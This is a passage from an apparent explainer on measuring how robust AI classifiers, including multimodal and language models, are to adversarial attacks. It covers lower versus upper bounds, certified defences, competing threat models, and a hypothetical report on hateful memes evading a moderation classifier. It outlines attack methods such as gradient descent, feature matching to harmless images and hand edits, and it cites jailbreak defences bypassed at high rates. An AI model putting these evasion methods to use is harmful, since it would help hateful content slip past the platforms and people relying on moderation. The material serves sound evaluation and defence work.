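These calculations bound R(a) only for the attack that the researchers ran. The best achievable rate may be higher, because the same set may contain a better attack. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, one recent attack without access succeeded in at most 4% of cases, but M-Attack-V2 reached 97%. More trials of the weaker attack would have measured its low rate more precisely but provided no information about the stronger one.

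A test also finds failures only on the kinds of input it includes. A classifier might resist every altered photograph in a test set and still fail on drawings, if the set contained no drawings. Kaur notes that a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use, unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use.

Measured attack success rates have often risen sharply once attackers adapted to the system. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. These defences were designed to stop text jailbreaks and instructions hidden in data, so the increase may differ for images.

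Something similar happened earlier in research on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be incorrect.

### Upper bounds

Only a method that covers every permitted attack can show that the best achievable rate is low. When the set of permitted attacks is very small, an evaluator can try them all. For example, a light edit to the skunk meme's 28-character caption can change only one character, and with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are about 5,700 ways to do that. An evaluator with access to the classifier could test each one and know for certain whether any works. A 60-character caption would allow four edits and close to 10^15 combinations, which is too many to test, and testing every permitted change to an image is also infeasible.

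Certified robustness replaces this search with a proof that no change to a given input, within a stated limit, can alter the system's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the system labels correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and so gives an upper bound on the attack's success.

Unlike a lower bound, which carries over to stronger attackers, an upper bound carries over to weaker ones. A proof that no permitted change succeeds holds whatever the attacker knows. A certificate against full access therefore also covers attackers with only the feature extractor, only queries or no access, as long as they make only the changes that the proof covers.

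In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first certified defence for multimodal models. One test used a system that recognises emotions in short videos, each with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. The defence randomly selects five image frames and 1,000 audio frames and runs the model on only those to get a label. It does this 100 times and returns the most common label.

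An attacker who alters only a few frames will miss many of these selections entirely. With eight image frames and eight audio frames altered, about 61% of possible selections contain no altered frame, so the model's answer on them can't change. In the worst case, the other 39% all switch from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses 39 percentage points and the runner-up gains 39, so the answer is safe if the original lead was at least 78 points. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the condition for altered frames is

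p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)

where p_A and p_B are the shares of selections that give the winning label and the runner-up, and q is the share that contains no altered frame. The defence can't test every selection, so it estimates p_A and p_B from the 100 it has drawn and allows for sampling error. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for more than 40% of the test videos at eight altered frames of each kind, but for none at ten. The zero comes from the test's settings and doesn't show that ten altered frames would fool the system on every video. With ten altered frames, about 54% of selections are untouched, and the required lead rises to about 93 points. Even if all 100 selections agree, the method can conclude only that the winning label's true share is at least about 91.5%, which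 is too low to establish that lead. No video could have passed at these settings, however robust the model was. More selections would make guarantees possible for up to 11 altered frames. Beyond that, fewer than half of selections are untouched and the proof can't work.

To turn certified accuracy into a limit on the attack success rate, we also need the accuracy without an attack:

best achievable rate ≤ 1 − certified accuracy / accuracy without an attack

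Wang and colleagues show accuracy without an attack only in a chart. If it were 60%, a certified accuracy of 40% at eight frames would limit the attacker to flipping a third of the correct labels. If it were 80%, the limit would be half. They ran no attack for comparison, so the best achievable rate at eight frames could be anywhere from zero up to that limit. At ten frames, it could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

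The guarantee also depends on the type of change. It covered more than 60% of the videos against an attacker who could only delete ten frames, more than 40% against one who could only add ten, and none against one who could modify ten. It does not cover an attacker who changes every frame by one brightness level, because that alters all 108 image frames. It would therefore not help against the attacks on memes, which change many pixels slightly. It also applies only to the system with random selection and voting, which needs 100 runs of the model for each video.

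*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that certified defences had not yet reached the robustness of adversarial training, which has no proven guarantee. This compares a proven minimum for certified defences with a figure for adversarial training measured only against the attacks tried so far. Some of the gap may be real, and some may exist only because nobody has yet found stronger attacks on adversarially trained models.

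## Which attacker an evaluation should assume

A team testing a classifier rarely has time to test it against every kind of attacker, and researchers disagree about which to choose. Some assume an attacker with full access, because a defence that holds against that attacker also holds against weaker ones. Others assume the attackers a system actually faces, most of whom seem never to compute a gradient.

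### The case for full access

Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Designs leak and competitors take products apart, so security should depend on the key, which the owner can change.

They accept that a defender may keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can learn anything about it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions, as long as the attacker is assumed to know how the defender generates it. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector.

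A classifier's weights are hard to replace after a leak, and keeping them secret gives limited protection. Retraining a large model takes time and money, and the new model may share many of the old one's weaknesses. Even if the weights never leak, queries reveal something about how the model behaves, and images made on public surrogate models can fool it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues would grant every attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. They also reject artificial limits on computing power. Two defences are equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often against both, even if it takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other.

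The worst case matters even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search may find one.

Past defences support this position. Many looked strong until researchers attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked, including most of the 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed. Developers can also test full-access attacks easily, since they already have the weights.

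### The case for the attackers a system has

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected that most papers on defences against small image changes addressed no specific security problem. They asked researchers who claim a security motive to give at least one plausible example of an attacker who fits their threat model.

One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright check. The viewers want the stream to work, so they put up with cropping or even a recording of a television screen. A limit of a few brightness levels per pixel therefore doesn't describe the changes this pirate can make.

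Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers whose changes must go unnoticed from those who only have to preserve the content and those who can submit anything that conveys a required message. Someone who posts a hateful meme usually belongs to the last group, because they can use any picture that conveys the insult. A success rate measured with pixel changes limited to 8/255 is still a lower bound on how often this person could succeed, but it leaves out most of their options.

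The best-known evidence on real attackers comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which examined a commercial phishing detector that uses image classifiers to check screenshots of web pages. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. They studied those 100 closely and found that the most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). These tricks take little effort, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

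This doesn't prove that nobody used gradients, as Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged when they presented the paper in 2023 with a slide that read "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also overrepresents clumsy attacks because it contains only pages with a middling phishing score. A well-optimised page could have scored as clearly harmless and never reached an analyst.

Other reports support this. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else. IT Brew, a technology news site, describes phishers who pad their emails with dummy text to get them past AI filters. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks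 on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that outsiders have neither the gradients nor a convenient way to query the system.

A real attacker also has to beat more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's content classifier as the last of four layers. The earlier layers look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them.

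These layers probably help less against hateful memes than against spam, because an ordinary person who posts one hateful meme from a real account gives the first three layers little to detect. Detection then depends mostly on the classifier.

### A guarantee or a forecast

The two positions largely answer different questions. A guarantee covers what any attacker within a threat model could do, however unlikely they are to try. A forecast estimates how much harm attackers will cause, so it depends on how many people use each method:

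expected evasions = Σ (attempts with a method × its success rate)

Suppose a classifier catches 8,000 hateful memes a week. Posters retry 400 of them with hand edits, which work 30% of the time, and another four with a gradient attack, which works 95% of the time. The hand edits get about 120 memes through and the gradient attack about four, so a platform that wants to reduce harm this month should defend against hand edits first.

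The forecast can change even if the classifier doesn't. If someone turns the gradient attack into a free app and half of the 400 switch to it, the weekly total rises from about 124 to about 254. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks, not computing an adversarial example. Coding agents have since made that kind of engineering cheaper, so evidence from 2022 about what attackers bother to do may be out of date.

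Attackers who don't use gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, much as Evtimov and colleagues did with captions. Assuming that an attacker doesn't use gradients therefore rules out fewer attacks than assuming that the attacker doesn't optimise at all.

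Both groups qualify their positions. Carlini and colleagues say that a test of a spam filter against outsiders should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. Apruzzese and colleagues think it is appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, and object mainly to expecting companies to prioritize them. Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of research on adversarial examples, co-wrote both the 2018 paper by Gilmer's group and the 2019 paper by Carlini's.

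Apruzzese and colleagues value defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues, however, see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. The two views are compatible if the test limits the attacker's access but not their knowledge that the defence exists. For example, a platform could tell its testers that it blurs every image before classification, but withhold the model's weights.

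*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six of the threat models it examined apply to systems in use, but that research often assumes that attackers have information they would not usually have.

### Matching the assumption to the deployment

For an **open-weight model**, the developer should assume that the attacker has full access and adapts to any defence built into the model. Withdrawing the model later doesn't help much, because people keep their copies. Attackers wouldn't have full access to a private successor, but they might be able to use the old weights as a close surrogate for it.

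For a **closed system on an unchanged public encoder**, an evaluation should assume feature-extractor access even if the developer has never named the encoder, because only a few encoders are popular and an attacker can make an image that works on several at once. If people can also post images and see what happens to them, the test should combine the encoder with queries. Outsiders would no longer have the exact extractor if the developer retrained the encoder privately. A leak of the remaining weights would give them full access.

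For a **closed system with its own encoder behind an interface**, a realistic outside attacker can query the system and use public models as surrogates. The developer should let testers do both, and show them exactly what a customer would see. The attacker becomes stronger if the system returns scores or image vectors instead of a verdict, and gains dataset access if the developer publishes the training data.

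Some closed systems reveal even less. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users can't readily tell whether, when or why it acted on their input. A moderation system that uses several signals at once and removes posts after an unpredictable delay leaves the attacker with almost no access.

The developer of such a system also has an advantage over attackers who use a fixed method. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model always produces the same kind of input, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. This defense stops working once the attacker can adjust the method to the retrained model. A private full-access test is still worthwhile because it gives the developer an idea of how much damage a leak would do.

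An evaluation of a **classifier on the user's device** should also assume that the attacker has full access. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models did not protect the models at all. Moving the classifier to a server would limit attackers to queries, but it would also mean sending users' pictures there.

### How NIST defines the attacker's knowledge

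The NIST taxonomy separates what attackers know from what they can do. It counts query access as a capability, along with others such as control over the training data, the source code or the inputs at test time.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box or black-box. They include adaptive attacks in the white-box category, which they say is for testing systems against worst-case adversaries, and they call black-box attacks the most practical. An attacker who knows the weights but not the training data counts as gray-box.

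Someone who downloads an open-weight model without its training data is therefore a gray-box attacker. But the taxonomy's chapter on evasion attacks describes the white-box attacker as knowing the architecture and parameters, and doesn't mention training data. The gray-box category also groups this person, who can compute all of the model's gradients, with someone who knows only the architecture and can't compute any of them.

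Research papers are no more consistent. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that used "white-box" for an attacker who had the model but not the training data, and another that called nearly the same attacker "gray-box". A third said in one sentence that its attacker had no access to the target model and had access to it through an interface. Many papers also said the attacker sees "a probability" without specifying which one.

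A system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, would be hard to use if it had the same gaps. If a card reports that image attacks succeeded 2% of the time, readers also need to know what the attackers had access to, what they saw after each attempt, how many attempts they had and whether they adapted to the safeguards.

### A worked report

A hypothetical platform checks image posts with a classifier. The classifier uses an unmodified public vision encoder, followed by a private fusion network trained on the platform's own moderation records. Users see only whether a post stays up.

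The platform first sets out its threat model in the form that Chouldechova and colleagues use. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the altered meme harmless and at least two of three people still find it hateful. The cases are 500 hateful memes, each with a different caption, drawn at random from those the classifier caught last month. Tests that needed more human work used 200 of them, and the last test used 300. The table lists the conditions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets (from Wilson's method, which also works for rates near zero).

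| Attacker | Permitted changes | Attempts per meme | Measured rate | Strongest attack tried | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | Any edit that keeps the insult | 3 posts | 31% (25–38%) | Edits chosen by paid volunteers | People like these can get at least 25% through |
| Skilled, no access | 8/255 per pixel | 1 post | 18% (15–22%) | Four public encoders, not including the platform's | At least 15% without the right encoder |
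| Feature-extractor access | 8/255 per pixel | 1 post | 42% (38–46%) | Feature matching to a harmless picture | At least 38% for anyone who identifies the encoder |
| Feature-extractor access and queries | 8/255 per pixel | 10 posts | 60% (53–67%) | Feature matching, with a new target picture after each removal | At least 53% if the account survives ten posts |
| Full access | 8/255 per pixel | 1 post, after unlimited offline tests | 94% (92–96%) | Gradient descent through the whole classifier, ten starts | At least 92% if the weights leak |
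| Skilled, no access | 2/255 per pixel | 1 post | 0% (0–1.3%) | The same four public encoders | This attack rarely works at 2/255; a better one might |

The claims in the first five rows use the low end of the interval because each rate is a lower bound. They apply to the tested version of the classifier and to memes like those in the sample.

The 18% success rate gives the platform no reassurance, since anyone can download its encoder. The 42% and 60% rates are better guides to what a skilled outsider could do today. The 94% rate rules out any claim that the classifier resists small image changes in the worst case, and shows how much the platform's security depends on keeping the fusion network secret.

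The volunteers' 31% is the most useful figure for a forecast, but only if they try about as hard as real users do. The platform would also have to use its own records to estimate how many people edit and repost a meme after it is removed.

The number of attempts doesn't show how much work an attack took. In a 2021 phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning team of two fooled every detector with 320 queries, but made its last submission on day 42. A competitor working alone used 608 queries and had finished by day 12. The platform should therefore also record the hours of skilled work behind each row, since an attack that takes a specialist a week per meme poses a different risk from one that takes a minute.
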